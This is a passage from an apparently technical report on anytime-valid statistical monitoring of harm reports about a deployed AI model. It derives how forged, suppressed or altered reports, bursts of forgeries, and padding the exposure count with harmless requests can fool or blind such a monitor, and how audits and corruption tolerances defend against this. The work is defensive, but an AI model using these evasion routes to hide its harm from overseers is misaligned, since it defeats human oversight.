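Deletion is a different kind of corruption, which *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* calls subtractive contamination and for which it derives the least favourable pair. Someone who deletes 1% of all records can barely make a sound model look worse, because removing harmless records raises the harmful share only from 10 to 10.1 per million. But the same person can delete every harmful record if harmful records make up less than 1% of the total.

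The table compares these readings with 1% of reports, which is derived in the next part. All rates are per million interactions, and the tolerated rate is 10.

| What "1%" allows | Highest rate a sound model can show | True rate above which detection is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Changing 1% of labels after seeing them | 10,010 | 20,010 |
| Replacing a random 1% of labels | 10,010 | 10,111 |
| Deleting 1% of all records | 10.1 | 10,010 |
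| Forging 1% of arriving reports | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Suppressing 1% of genuine reports | 10 | 10.1 |

### A share of the reports

If all 10,000 wrong labels in a million were false accusations, the log would be 99.9% false. Someone who says that 1% of incident reports are forged has a much milder problem in mind. Let the forged share η be the largest fraction of arriving reports that may be fabricated, and let μ₀ be the tolerated rate of genuine reports. If reports arrive at a total rate λ, genuine ones arrive at a rate of at least (1 − η)λ. For a sound model this is at most μ₀, so

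λ ≤ μ₀/(1 − η).

Call this limit μ_η. With η = 1% it is 10.1 per million, and with η = 20% it is 12.5. The operator can put it in place of the tolerated rate in the Poisson e-process:

E = exp(θN − (e^θ − 1)μ_η V),

where N is the number of reports, V is the exposure in millions of interactions and θ is any positive number.

To prove that E is still valid, consider a very small amount of further use, dV. A report arrives with probability λ dV and raises E by a fraction e^θ − 1. The exposure itself lowers E by a fraction (e^θ − 1)μ_η dV. The expected relative change is therefore

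(e^θ − 1)(λ − μ_η) dV,

which is never positive, because λ is at most μ_η. So E starts at 1 and does not grow on average, whatever has happened before, which makes it a test supermartingale. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) gives Ville's inequality for continuous time as well as for separate steps, and the probability that E ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α.

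Lindon and Kallus prove the case where the arrival rate is fixed in advance and equals the null rate. The argument above also covers a forger who watches the log and adjusts the forgery rate in response, as long as the probability that the next report is forged never exceeds η. It does not cover a forger who sends a batch of forgeries at a chosen moment.

The proof uses η only to limit the total arrival rate, so the false-alarm guarantee can hold even when most reports are forged. If a very safe model generates one genuine report per million interactions, forgers can add up to 11.5 per million without pushing the total above the limit of 12.5. Forgeries would then make up 92% of the log, and the guarantee would still hold.

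For η = 20%, the feared rate of 20 is 1.6 times the new limit, and the e-process becomes

E = 1.6ᴺ · exp(−7.5V).

Under the original formula, the log of 23 reports after 1.2 million interactions gave an e-value of 51.5, above the alarm threshold of 20. Under the revised formula, the same log gives about 6.1, so it no longer raises an alarm. After that many interactions, the operator now needs 26 reports to raise an alarm instead of 22.

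The allowance also delays the detection of real harm. If the model causes 20 harmful events per million interactions and every report is genuine, log-evidence grows by 20 ln 1.6 − 7.5, or 1.90 nats per million interactions, compared with 3.86 without the allowance. By the same first-order estimate, the expected exposure before an alarm rises from about 0.8 to 1.6 million interactions. Forged reports about a harmful model only make the alarm come sooner. If they make up the full 20% of all reports that the allowance permits, reports arrive at 25 per million interactions and the expected exposure drops to 0.7 million.

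### Suppressed reports

If someone keeps a share s of genuine reports out of the log, the proof above still applies, but evidence of real harm accumulates more slowly.

At a true rate of 20 per million with s = 20%, only 16 reports per million arrive. The bet tuned to 20 then gains just 0.02 nats per million interactions, and an alarm would take about 150 million. The operator can do much better by tuning the bet to the 16 reports that are expected to arrive:

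E = 1.28ᴺ · exp(−3.5V).

The retuned bet gains 0.45 nats per million interactions and reaches the alarm line after about 6.7 million. If nobody suppresses reports, it needs about 2.1 million interactions instead of 1.6 million. An operator who suspects suppression should therefore accept the smaller bet, since it delays the alarm by half a million interactions if there is no suppression and brings it forward by more than 140 million if there is. Averaging over many possible multiples, as Lindon and Kallus do, removes the need to guess s.

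The next table gives the expected number of interactions, in millions, before an alarm when the true rate is 20 per million. In each case the bet is tuned to the rate at which genuine reports arrive. No forgeries actually occur, which is the worst case for detection.

| Forged share the test allows for | No suppression | 20% suppressed | 40% suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 2.0 | 16 |
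| 1% | 0.80 | 2.1 | 18 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 86 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 6.7 | impossible |
| 40% | 9.6 | impossible | impossible |

Detection becomes impossible when a harmful model with suppressed reports can produce the same log as a sound model with forged ones. For a true harm rate r, this happens when

(1 − s)r ≤ μ₀/(1 − η).

Suppose η = 20% of the reports in the log are forged and s = 37.5% of harmful events never reach it. A model that causes 20 harmful events per million then produces 12.5 genuine reports per million. A model at the tolerated rate of 10, with one forged report for every four genuine ones, also produces a log with 12.5 reports per million. The two logs have the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the models. If both shares are 20%, the true rate has to exceed 15.6 per million before monitoring can show that it is above the tolerated rate.

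### From a report rate to a harm rate

So far every harmful event has produced exactly one report unless someone suppressed it. In reality many people who suffer harm never report it, and some who report harm are mistaken about the cause. Let a be the probability that a harmful interaction leads to a report, and b the probability that a harmless one does. If h is the harm rate and R the report rate, then R = ah + b(1 − h), so

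h = (R − b)/(a − b).

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, apply a version of this formula to groups of users and measure reporting rates relative to the population average. They point out that nobody can estimate the true and false reporting rates directly from the reports.

The harm rate is highly uncertain even when nobody has deliberately forged reports. Suppose 20 reports arrive per million interactions. If none are false, the harm rate is 40 per million if half of all harmful events are reported, and 200 per million if a tenth are. Harmless interactions are so numerous that even a tiny value of b matters. If one harmless interaction in 50,000 leads to a mistaken report, those mistakes account for all 20 reports and the harm rate may be zero.

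An operator who cannot measure a may still be able to bracket it. Suppose a lies between a_low and a_high, the tolerated harm rate is h₀, and η covers both mistaken and forged reports. A sound model can then produce up to a_high·h₀/(1 − η) reports per unit of use, and detecting a harm rate h₁ requires

a_low·h₁ > a_high·h₀/(1 − η).

If between 10% and 20% of harmful events lead to a report and η is 20%, the test can reliably detect an excess only when the harm rate is more than 2.5 times the tolerated level. This operator cannot reliably detect a doubling, because a rise in reporting from 10% to 20%, perhaps after press coverage, would look the same. Setting a_high to 1 always gives a valid test, provided no event is reported twice. But if only 10% of harmful events lead to a report, that test cannot reliably detect an excess until the harm rate exceeds 125 per million.

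The operator has less need to know the harm rate if *a* can be assumed constant. The operator can then use an earlier report rate as the baseline and test whether the report rate has doubled, without knowing how much harm either rate represents. Dai and colleagues similarly compare groups by assuming only that reporting does not differ too much between them. Neither approach helps with harm that nobody reports, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that individual reporting cannot capture some types and levels of harm.

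### When nobody knows the share

All these limits require a value for η or ε. The impossibility result that Khosravi and Huo cite, on intervals without a known limit on contamination, comes from an appendix by Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*. Their main subject is an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and sees some of the rewards corrupted. They show that an anytime-valid upper limit on an average is equivalent to a family of sequential tests, each of which must decide whether the average lies below some threshold. The expected number of observations that such a test needs is at least

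log(1/δ)/K,

where δ is the allowed error probability and K is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that corruption can leave between the actual distribution and one whose average is at or above the threshold.

If ε can be as high as one half, K is zero, because corruption can turn either distribution into the same equal mixture of the two. The test would then need infinitely many observations. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the test requires a known upper limit on ε that is below one half, but not the exact value of ε.

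The same reasoning applies to a log of reports. Any report rate above 10 per million could come from a sound model with enough forgeries, so an operator who puts no limit on η can never justify an alarm. The operator can detect a doubling of the harm rate only if the limit is below 50%, while any limit below 90% is enough to detect a tenfold increase.

Some data are informative about the harm rate even when a guarantee must cover the worst corruption. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) studies yes/no data under Huber contamination when the contaminated fraction ε is unknown. If about 10% of the labels are "harmful", the true rate may be 10%, or it may be zero with 10% contamination. A valid interval must contain both values, however many labels there are. But if every label is "harmless", the true rate must be close to zero, because contamination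 below one half cannot hide most of the harm. The upper limit on the true rate is then 4 log(2/α)/n for n labels, which is about 15 per million for a million labels and an α of 5%.

When harm is rare, an operator with only a rough limit on ε may be able to rule out a high harm rate but cannot confirm one. An alarm requires a lower limit on the harm rate that is above the tolerated level, and corruption alone could account for all of a small number of harmful labels. Even the upper limit, which is used to rule out a high rate, depends on Huber's model, so it fails if someone seeks out the harmful records and changes them. It also assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so it is not guaranteed to hold if the operator checks it after every label.

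Using counts from batches of labels helps somewhat. Cho and colleagues also consider this case, where contamination replaces the counts of some batches and leaves the rest alone. The genuine counts have a recognisable spread, which limits how well corrupted batches can imitate a different rate, and the interval narrows as the batches grow. A forger could avoid this check by adding a few reports to every batch.

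*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that a valid confidence interval for the mean of normally distributed data has to be exponentially wider when ε is unknown, even if the data are clean. With n clean observations, the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the statistician knows they are clean, but only in proportion to 1/√(log n) otherwise. Ignoring constant factors, a million observations give a width of 0.001 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies the same problem for many means at once and explains that the extra width is needed because the interval has to remain valid under contamination, even if the data contain none.

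Comparing recent reports with an older, trusted collection gives an operator only limited information about ε. Inouzhe (2026), in *Certifying Total-Variation Contamination by Betting on Trimmed Kernel Witnesses*, shows that comparing two samples can prove that their distributions differ by at least some amount. Applied to hospital records, the method showed with 95% confidence that patients who received a heart catheter differed from those who did not by more than 0.35 in total variation. But without further assumptions, no comparison of continuous measurements can give an informative upper limit on the difference, because distributions can differ in fine detail that a finite sample does not reveal. Even if recent incident reports matched the trusted ones perfectly, some could still be forged, since a forger may copy the style of genuine reports.

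### What a wrong guess costs

If the operator guesses too high, the false-alarm guarantee still holds and the only drawback is a longer wait. In the running example, allowing for 20% forgeries when 10% would have been enough increases the expected wait from 1.0 to 1.6 million interactions.

Guessing too low can be far more serious. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* gives an example in which a test's ε is slightly too small and its probability of a wrong decision tends to 1 as the data accumulate. Each observation has three possible outcomes. Two are common and only weakly informative, and the third is rare and occurs only under the first hypothesis. At the true level of corruption, an adversary can make the rare outcome equally frequent under both hypotheses, so it no longer helps to distinguish them. A test designed for slightly less corruption still counts each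 occurrence in favour of the first hypothesis. If the second hypothesis is true, these small errors eventually outweigh the evidence from the two common outcomes.

This result shows the method's limits more than what to expect in an incident log. By the paper's formula for the average evidence, setting ε 10% too low causes this failure only if the true corruption is below about five per million. At one per million, it would take more than 100 billion observations to distinguish the drift towards the wrong answer from chance variation.

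The Poisson monitor degrades more gradually. Suppose the operator allows for 20% forgeries, the model is exactly at the tolerated rate, and the actual forged share is higher. At 25%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is between 8% and 11% instead of at most 5%. At 30%, it is between 20% and 25%. Above about 37%, log-evidence rises on average, so a false alarm is eventually certain. With the smaller bet that guards against suppression, a false alarm becomes certain at about 30%.

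### What an audit can supply

The operator can estimate the forged share, η, by investigating a random sample of reports. If 100 audited reports include no forgeries, the 95% upper limit on η solves (1 − η)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives 2.95%. Five forgeries in 100 would give an upper limit of about 10%. These limits are low enough to be useful, since η = 3% raises the tolerated report rate only from 10 to 10.3 per million.

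The same method is impractical for labels on all interactions. To show that ε is below five per million, the operator would have to check about 600,000 labels and find no errors.

An audit can also be wrong, and its error counts towards the false-alarm level. If the audit limit is too low with probability at most α₁, and the monitor raises a false alarm with probability at most α₂ when the limit is correct, the overall probability of a false alarm is at most α₁ + α₂. Using 5% for each would allow 10% in total. To keep the total at 5%, the operator has to divide it between the audit and the monitor, and the division affects the result. The table applies two divisions to the log of 23 reports in 1.2 million interactions, after an earlier audit of 100 reports that found no forgeries.

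| Error allowed to audit and monitor | Upper limit on η | Alarm line | E | Alarm | Expected exposure at a true rate of 20 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 2.5% | 3.6% | 40 | 34.6 | no | 1.05 |
| 1% and 4% | 4.5% | 25 | 31.5 | yes | 0.94 |

The second division works better here because a stricter audit limit raises the null rate only slightly, while a stricter monitor raises the alarm line much more. The operator must choose the division before seeing the log, since otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the answer they prefer. With either division, the monitor is much faster than it would be if it assumed 20% forgeries without an audit.

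If the audit draws on the same log the monitor uses, the operator also needs to fix in advance the factor by which each report multiplies E. A higher audit limit can then only lower E, and α₁ + α₂ still bounds the overall error. This argument no longer holds if the operator retunes the factor after the audit.

The bound on η also depends on how many forgeries the auditors recognise. A clean sample of 100 shows that η is below 2.95% if they catch every forgery, but only that it is below 5.9% if they catch half. An operator can check a complaint about a particular answer against the stored conversation. A claim that someone later suffered an injury at home is much harder to check, so a skilled forger would prefer to make such claims.

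An audit of past reports is also little help against forgers who start later. Suppose the operator uses the second division in the table, and forgers then begin to supply 20% of the reports about a model whose harm rate equals the tolerated rate. The probability that the monitor ever gives a false alarm rises from at most 4% to between 15% and 20%. If forgers supply more than about 32% of the reports, the monitor is certain to give a false alarm eventually. Publishing the audit result could also help forgers choose when to begin.

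Continued random audits make this harder, because forgers cannot tell which reports the auditors will pick. But rare harm produces few reports. If auditors check a random quarter of the reports and a fifth of all reports are forged, the first forgery they examine will be, on average, the fifth report they check. By then about 20 reports have arrived, which takes 1.6 million interactions. Collecting the original 100 reports takes about 10 million interactions at the tolerated rate.

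Because there are so few reports, the operator can usually check every one before counting it. The relevant corrupted percentage, s, is then the forged share of the reports that pass. Suppose up to half of all incoming reports may be forged, which makes a doubling of the harm rate impossible to detect without a check. If the check lets through 10% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine reports, forgeries make up at most 10% of the reports that pass, so s is 10%. A properly tuned monitor would then detect a true rate of 20 per million after about 1.7 million interactions. However, the check's error rates are assumptions, and forgers will learn to imitate reports that pass.

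Inspecting the log cannot reveal reports that never reached it. To estimate s, an outside body could submit test reports through the ordinary channels and count how many arrive. If it submits 100 and all of them arrive, the 95% upper limit on the suppressed share is again about 3%, provided that whoever handles the reports cannot recognise the tests. This method measures only what happens after submission, so it misses users who gave up before writing anything.

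## Theory of bursts of forged reports and reports altered after being seen

Even if an audit shows that only a few per cent of reports are forged over a year, many of those forgeries could arrive in the same hour. In the running example, a model at the tolerated rate generates about 100 genuine reports over 10 million interactions, so five forgeries would make up less than 5% of the log. If all five arrive in the first hour, they raise the evidence E from 1 to 32, past the alarm line of 20.

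An attacker who can see E needs fewer than five forged reports, because they can wait for a chance cluster of genuine reports and then add their own. Each forged report they can add halves the value that E must reach from genuine reports alone.

| Forged reports in reserve | Value that genuine evidence must reach | Probability of a false alarm at the tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.5–5% |
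| 1 | 10 | 5–10% |
| 2 | 5 | 10–20% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 20–40% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 40–80% |
| 5 | 0.625 (E starts at 1) | 100% |

Allowing for a forged share η hardly helps against a burst, because during a burst the next report is certain to be forged. A monitor that allows for 1% forgeries still fails after five forged reports at the start, and one that allows for 20% fails after seven.

### Why a per-step limit cannot describe a burst

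Khosravi and Huo prove that raising the limit does not solve the problem. They study votes between two AI models where, under the null hypothesis, the promoted model has at most an even chance of winning each vote. A forged vote is a certain win, so its total-variation distance from a vote won with probability p is 1 − p, which is at least 1/2 under the null hypothesis. A per-step limit ε therefore allows for a forged win only if ε is at least 1/2. But with ε that large, the null hypothesis would include every win probability from 0 to 1, because all of them lie within 1/2 of an even chance. A valid test could then not detect a better model with probability above α.

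The required limit, ε, is even larger when harm is rare. If the tolerated probability of harm is 0.00001, ε must be at least 0.99999 to allow a report that is certain to be labelled "harmful". The robust tests of Saha and Ramdas and the confidence sequences of Wang and Ramdas limit corruption per observation, so neither covers an attacker who saves up forged reports and submits them all at once.

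### Counting the corrupted records

The alternative is to count corrupted records over the whole log. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) measures total corruption in the problem that *CRIMED* also studies, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options. The total, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change an adversary makes to any option's reward in that round. The paper's algorithm does not need to know C, and the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option grows in proportion to C, apart from logarithmic factors. It runs several learners in parallel, from fast ones that tolerate little corruption to slow ones that tolerate more.

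A monitor needs a statement about evidence instead. Khosravi and Huo publish a number with each claim, the corruption tolerance B, and the full claim becomes "model i is better than model j, unless more than B of the records so far are corrupt". Let F be the number of corrupt records at a given time, which the publisher does not know. A tolerance is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

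P(B ≥ F at some time) ≤ α.

The probability that any published claim is ever false is at most α, however large F is. If the evidence supports no claim, B is −1. If nobody tampers with the log, F is 0 and the guarantee is the ordinary anytime-valid one.

### Three kinds of attacker

Every attacker in this theory sees each published tolerance and may corrupt any number of records. Khosravi and Huo distinguish the attackers by what else they know when they act.

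- A predictable attacker decides whether to corrupt a record before its genuine value exists. Someone who files complaints from fake accounts is of this kind, and so is someone who overwrites a record without reading it.
- A value-dependent attacker sees the genuine value and then decides whether to replace it. A reviewer who reads each label and changes some of them can do this.
- An offline attacker knows every genuine value, including future ones. An example is a developer who has seen all the questions in a benchmark.

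*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) makes a similar distinction for samples of fixed size. An oblivious adversary must choose which observations to corrupt, and how, before seeing any of them, while an adaptive adversary sees the sample first.

### The capped bet and the price of a corrupt record

Let W be 1 if model i wins a vote, 0 if it loses and 1/2 for a tie. As with labelled interactions, each vote multiplies the bettor's wealth K by

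1 + λ(W − 1/2),

where the bet λ may vary but never exceeds a cap below 2. With λ at the cap, a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ/2 and a loss by 1 − λ/2, so no single record can change the wealth by more than a known factor. A forged record can add at most

c_ins = log(1 + λ/2)

to the log of the wealth. Replacing a loss by a win both removes the loss and adds the win, so it can add up to

c_rep = log((1 + λ/2)/(1 − λ/2)).

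These are the insertion cost and the replacement cost. The tolerance is the evidence beyond the alarm line, divided by the cost c of one corrupt record and rounded down:

B = ⌊log(αK)/c⌋, or −1 if αK is below 1.

Suppose model i wins 600 of 1,000 votes and λ is 0.2. The log of the wealth is 15.0 nats, which is 12.0 above the alarm line of 3.0 for α = 5%. Each forged win adds 0.095 nats and each loss altered to a win adds 0.201, so the claim still holds if up to 126 votes were forged or up to 60 were altered.

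After 1,000 votes, halving the bet to 0.1 lowers the tolerance to 118 forged votes. After 5,000 votes with the same share of wins, however, the smaller bet tolerates 835 forged votes and the larger one 757. Small bets take longer to reach the alarm line but then tolerate more corruption, like the slow learners of Lykouris and colleagues. Khosravi and Huo therefore run 14 bets at once. For each candidate number b, they take the most that one forged vote can add to each bet's log-wealth, subtract b times that amount from the bet's log-wealth, and average the resulting wealths. The published tolerance is the largest b for which this average is still at least 1/α. If they subtracted the same amount from every bet, it would have to be the largest amount, and the small bets would lose their advantage.

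### Why the tolerance is valid

For a predictable attacker, imagine a second bettor who makes the same bets but sits out every corrupt record. The attacker chose those records before their values existed, so sitting them out gives this bettor no advantage. The second bettor's wealth L is therefore a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies to it. The actual wealth K can exceed L by a factor of at most e^c for each corrupt record, so

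K ≤ e^(cF) · L.

If the published tolerance B is at least F, then K is at least e^(cF)/α, so L is at least 1/α. The probability that L ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This argument doesn't depend on when the forgeries occur, so it covers bursts.

The same comparison fails against a value-dependent attacker. If the attacker replaces only losses, a bettor who skips the replaced records avoids only losses and wins on average even when the null hypothesis is true. The proof therefore uses a bettor who bets on the genuine value of each replaced record. One replacement can then turn a factor of 1 − λ/2 into 1 + λ/2, and the publisher has to correct for it by c_rep.

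The replacement penalty also covers an offline attacker, who knows future records in advance, if every bet is constant. If the bets depend on the log, such an attacker could use corrupt records to influence them, and Khosravi and Huo leave that case open.

Khosravi and Huo also prove that neither deduction can be lowered for a constant bet. If the publisher deducts less than c_ins per forged vote, an attacker can make a false claim certain by forging enough wins at the start. For altered votes, suppose the two models are equally good and the attacker turns every loss into a win. Each alteration then comes with one genuine win on average, so the evidence grows by about 2c_ins per altered vote. If the publisher deducts less than that, the probability of a false claim tends to 1 as the attacker alters more votes. The deduction for an altered vote is slightly larger than 2c_ins, 0.201 instead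 of 0.191 in the example. Deductions between these two values fail once α is small enough.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* finds a similar factor of two for fixed samples. Up to constant factors, a test needs no more data when an adversary may alter a fraction ε of the observations than when an adversary may add a fraction 2ε, and the 2 cannot be improved in general. Letting the adversary see the whole dataset first has the same effect as raising ε by an arbitrarily small percentage. In both settings, the adversary does the extra damage by choosing which records to alter based on their values, and knowing later records adds little.

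Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove a broader but looser result for every type of corruption. A method that works against an adversary who has not seen the sample also works against one who has, if the statistician collects a polynomially larger sample and runs the method on a random subset of it. This is unattractive for monitoring rare harm because discarding reports delays the alarm.

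### How fast the tolerance grows

Suppose votes are independent, there are no ties and model i wins with probability 1/2 + δ. As the bets shrink, the tolerance approaches 2δ forged records per vote, or δ altered records per vote. For a model that wins 60% of votes, these limits are 20% of the log for forged records and 10% for altered ones.

No valid method can do better in the long run, because corruption of that size makes two equal models produce the same log. Suppose each new record is a forged win with probability 2δ and otherwise a fair vote. The chance of a recorded win is then

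2δ + (1 − 2δ)/2 = 1/2 + δ,

exactly as for the better model. For alterations, the attacker turns each loss into a win with probability 2δ. Half of the fair votes are losses, so the altered share is δ.

Reaching a tolerance of b takes on the order of log(1/α)/δ² + b/δ votes. The first term is what an ordinary sequential test needs, and the second is the extra votes required for protection, which grow only in proportion to b.

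### Carrying the idea to incident counts

Khosravi and Huo treat votes and benchmark results, so what follows is a derivation from their argument. Let μ₀ be the tolerated rate and μ₁ the feared rate. In the Poisson e-process of Lindon and Kallus, each report then multiplies E by μ₁/μ₀. If F of the reports are forged, E is exactly (μ₁/μ₀)^F times the value that the genuine reports alone would have given. The cost of a forged report is therefore log(μ₁/μ₀), and the tolerance is

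B = ⌊log(αE)/log(μ₁/μ₀)⌋, or −1 if αE is below 1.

If B is at least F, the evidence from the genuine reports alone has reached 1/α. For a model whose harm rate is within the tolerated rate, the probability that this ever happens is at most α, regardless of how many forged reports arrive or when.

In the clean example, with 23 reports after 1.2 million interactions, E is 51.5. The natural log of 0.05 × 51.5 is 0.95, and allowing for each forged report subtracts 0.69, so the alarm would still hold if one report were forged. This tolerance is the number of reports beyond the 22 needed for an alarm at this exposure.

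The proof assumes that genuine reports keep arriving at or below the tolerated rate whatever the forger does. If a forger's publicity leads honest users to file mistaken complaints, those complaints count as corrupt too.

Smaller bets raise the tolerance in the long run, as they do for votes. The next table assumes a true rate of 20 per million and exactly the expected number of reports, all genuine. The last three columns give how many forgeries the alarm would withstand for bets that multiply E by 2, 1.5 or 1.2 per report.

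| Interactions (millions) | Reports | Factor 2 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0 | no alarm |
| 2 | 40 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 23 | 30 | 28 |
| 10 | 200 | 51 | 69 | 73 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 274 | 376 | 435 |

For a factor m, the tolerated share of the log approaches 1 − (μ₀/μ₁)(m − 1)/log m when the true rate is μ₁. This is 28% for a factor of 2, 38% for 1.5 and 45% for 1.2. As m falls towards 1, (m − 1)/log m also approaches 1, so the share approaches

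1 − μ₀/μ₁,

which is 50% here. No valid method can exceed this for long, for the same reason that nobody can detect a doubling when half of the reports may be forged. The difference is that the count allows all the forgeries to arrive in one hour.

An operator who does not know which bet will be best can average several, each with its own penalty. An equal mixture of the three bets in the table would withstand at least 429 forgeries after 1,000 reports, compared with 274 for the doubling bet alone. In the clean example, the mixture still raises the alarm, with an average of about 28, but it withstands no forgeries.

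Looking at many models also reduces the tolerance for forged reports. Khosravi and Huo show that a developer who tests 27 private variants and publishes the best one has to raise the alarm line 27-fold, which lowers the tolerance by 35 forged votes when λ is 0.2. An operator who follows ten models and announces whichever looks worst should raise the alarm line from 20 to 200. At 1.2 million interactions per model, this raises the number of reports needed for an alarm from 22 to 25, so 23 reports can no longer trigger one.

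### What the alarm claims about the harm rate

Rejecting the hypothesis that the harm rate has always been tolerable shows only that it was too high at some point. Khosravi and Huo face the same issue with rankings. If a model wins 60% of its first 1,000 votes and 40% from then on, it is true forever that it once had an edge, but after 2,000 votes it no longer leads on average. To certify a lead on average so far, they replace the wealth by

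exp(γ · (sum of W − 1/2 over all t votes) − γ²t/8),

where γ is the bet size. Each forged vote then costs γ/2 − γ²/8 and each altered vote costs γ.

The Poisson monitor needs no such replacement, because the log of E is linear in the number of reports. If the average rate of genuine reports up to some moment is within the tolerated level, even if the rate was higher for a while, then E at that moment is at most (μ₁/μ₀)^F times a test supermartingale built from the true rates, and the earlier argument applies. The operator can therefore publish the stronger claim that the average harm rate so far exceeds 10 per million, unless more than B reports are forged.

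Someone could strengthen the evidence for a model in a ranking by withholding its losses, and Khosravi and Huo leave such attacks as an open problem. Suppressing reports in an incident log, however, can only weaken the evidence for an alarm, and each suppressed report reduces the tolerance by exactly one.

Someone can also distort E through the exposure, which a count of forged reports does not cover. If the log misses 69,000 harmless interactions, E is twice as large as it should be, as if someone had forged a report. Someone who wants to hide harm could cancel each report by having a program send 69,000 harmless requests. The tolerance therefore assumes an accurate count of genuine use.

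### Why altering a rare label costs no more than forging one

Now suppose that every interaction has a label, and that an insider changes some labels from harmless to harmful. For votes at even odds, an alteration harms the publisher about twice as much as a forgery because it not only adds a win but also removes a genuine loss, which would have lowered the wealth by about as much as a win raises it.

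When harm is rare, a harmless label is worth almost nothing, since it multiplies the evidence by 0.99999 in the running example. A forged harmful label adds log 2, or 0.69315 nats. An altered one adds

log 2 − log 0.99999,

or 0.69316 nats. The extra 0.00001 would matter only after tens of thousands of alterations.

For small bets, the ratio of the replacement cost to the insertion cost approaches 1/(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the tolerated probability of harm. This limit is 2 for votes at even odds, 1.11 for reviewers who tolerate 10% harmful labels, and 1.00001 for the running example. An operator who monitors rare harm can therefore use the replacement cost throughout, which protects against insiders and is barely larger than the insertion cost.

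The two threats are not equally serious, even though each forged or altered record does the same damage to the monitoring. A forger needs an account and a plausible story for every report, while an insider with access to the labels can choose from about a million harmless labels per million interactions and might change hundreds with a single command.

### Sequential tests against an adversary

In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) study a different problem. Each hypothesis has a set of distributions. Before every observation, an adversary who has seen the earlier observations picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The test tracks two log-likelihood ratios, one in favour of each hypothesis, and stops when either reaches its threshold. Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, so each ratio uses its own closest pair of distributions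 from the two sets.

The main result is that a sequential test can make the probabilities of false alarms and missed detections both fall at the best possible rate as it is allowed more observations. When the number of observations is fixed in advance, a faster fall in one means a slower fall in the other. If both error probabilities must be at most β, the expected number of observations needed to detect harm in the worst case approaches log(1/β)/D as β goes to 0, where D is the smallest divergence from a distribution in the harmful set to one in the sound set.

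For the reviewers' labels with 2% corruption, the two sets are harm probabilities of 8–12% and 18–22%. The closest pair is 12% and 18% in both directions, so the two ratios are the same and the test is the robust test for yes/no labels. D is 0.0151 nats, which gives about 199 labels at β = 5%, the same as the earlier estimate for that test.

This is still a per-step model. Modak and colleagues assume that all distributions in both sets give positive probability to the same outcomes, which rules out a record that is certain to be harmful. They also assume that the sound and harmful sets don't overlap, but widening the sound set until it nearly includes such a record would make them overlap. Their theory therefore does not cover bursts. Its error rates are limits for very small error probabilities, whereas a corruption tolerance is guaranteed at an ordinary α of 5%. However, the theory handles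 false alarms and missed harm together, even when an adversary keeps trying to make a harmful model look sound. Khosravi and Huo only bound how much tolerance each hostile record can remove from a correct claim and how long it takes to recover.

### Judging how many forgeries are plausible

The published claim holds only if no more than the tolerated number of reports are corrupted, which cannot be checked from the log. An alarm that withstands one forgery out of 23 reports is convincing only if two forgeries are implausible, and one annoyed user with two accounts could submit both. Khosravi and Huo point out that the tolerance is a number of records, not attackers, so a reader has to consider how easily someone can open accounts. A tolerance of 30 may be reassuring when each report requires a verified identity, but it means little when anyone can open 30 accounts in a few minutes.

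Readers need information from outside the log to judge the condition, just as the operator does to judge ε and η. But a claim with a corruption tolerance stays conditional on the unknown number, so readers with different information can each judge it for themselves. For example, a regulator that knows about a campaign against a company may reject an alarm that an outside researcher accepts.

Checking reports can replace some of this judgement. If the operator confirms 22 of the 23 reports against stored conversations, at most one can be forged, and the alarm stands whether or not the remaining one is genuine. With 100 reports after 5 million interactions and a bet with factor 1.5, confirming 70 is enough for the alarm to stand, and the operator does not have to investigate the other 30.

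An operator can also decide beforehand how many forged reports an alarm must be able to withstand before it triggers each response. A tolerance of zero might be enough to start an investigation, while withdrawing the model could require a tolerance larger than the number of reports any plausible campaign would forge. At a true rate of 20 per million, the bet with factor 1.5 first raises an alarm after about 1.0 million interactions. The alarm can withstand 10 forgeries after about 2.3 million interactions, and each further forgery adds about 0.13 million.

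## Theory of when the monitor may stop, restart or declare the model safe

An e-process lets the operator stop monitoring at any time, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the information that the null hypothesis is conditioned on. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that reports arrive at a rate of at most 10 per million interactions, given what has happened so far. "What has happened so far" may mean only the past numbers of reports and interactions, or it may also include the text of the reports, the news and everything else the operator knows. Statisticians call such a growing body of information a filtration.

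### Stopping while an attacker watches

Khosravi and Huo's guarantee covers attackers who watch the evidence because its null hypothesis is conditional on everything that happened before the next vote, including the published tolerances and the attacker's private random choices.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of null hypothesis to check whether an autonomous agent's surroundings match a model of them. In one example, under the model, each step succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure has a mean factor of at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. The bettor would not gain on average even if an adversary who knew the whole history picked a new probability from that range before every step.

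Watching E is therefore harmless in itself, although forging reports is not.

### Stopping on outside information

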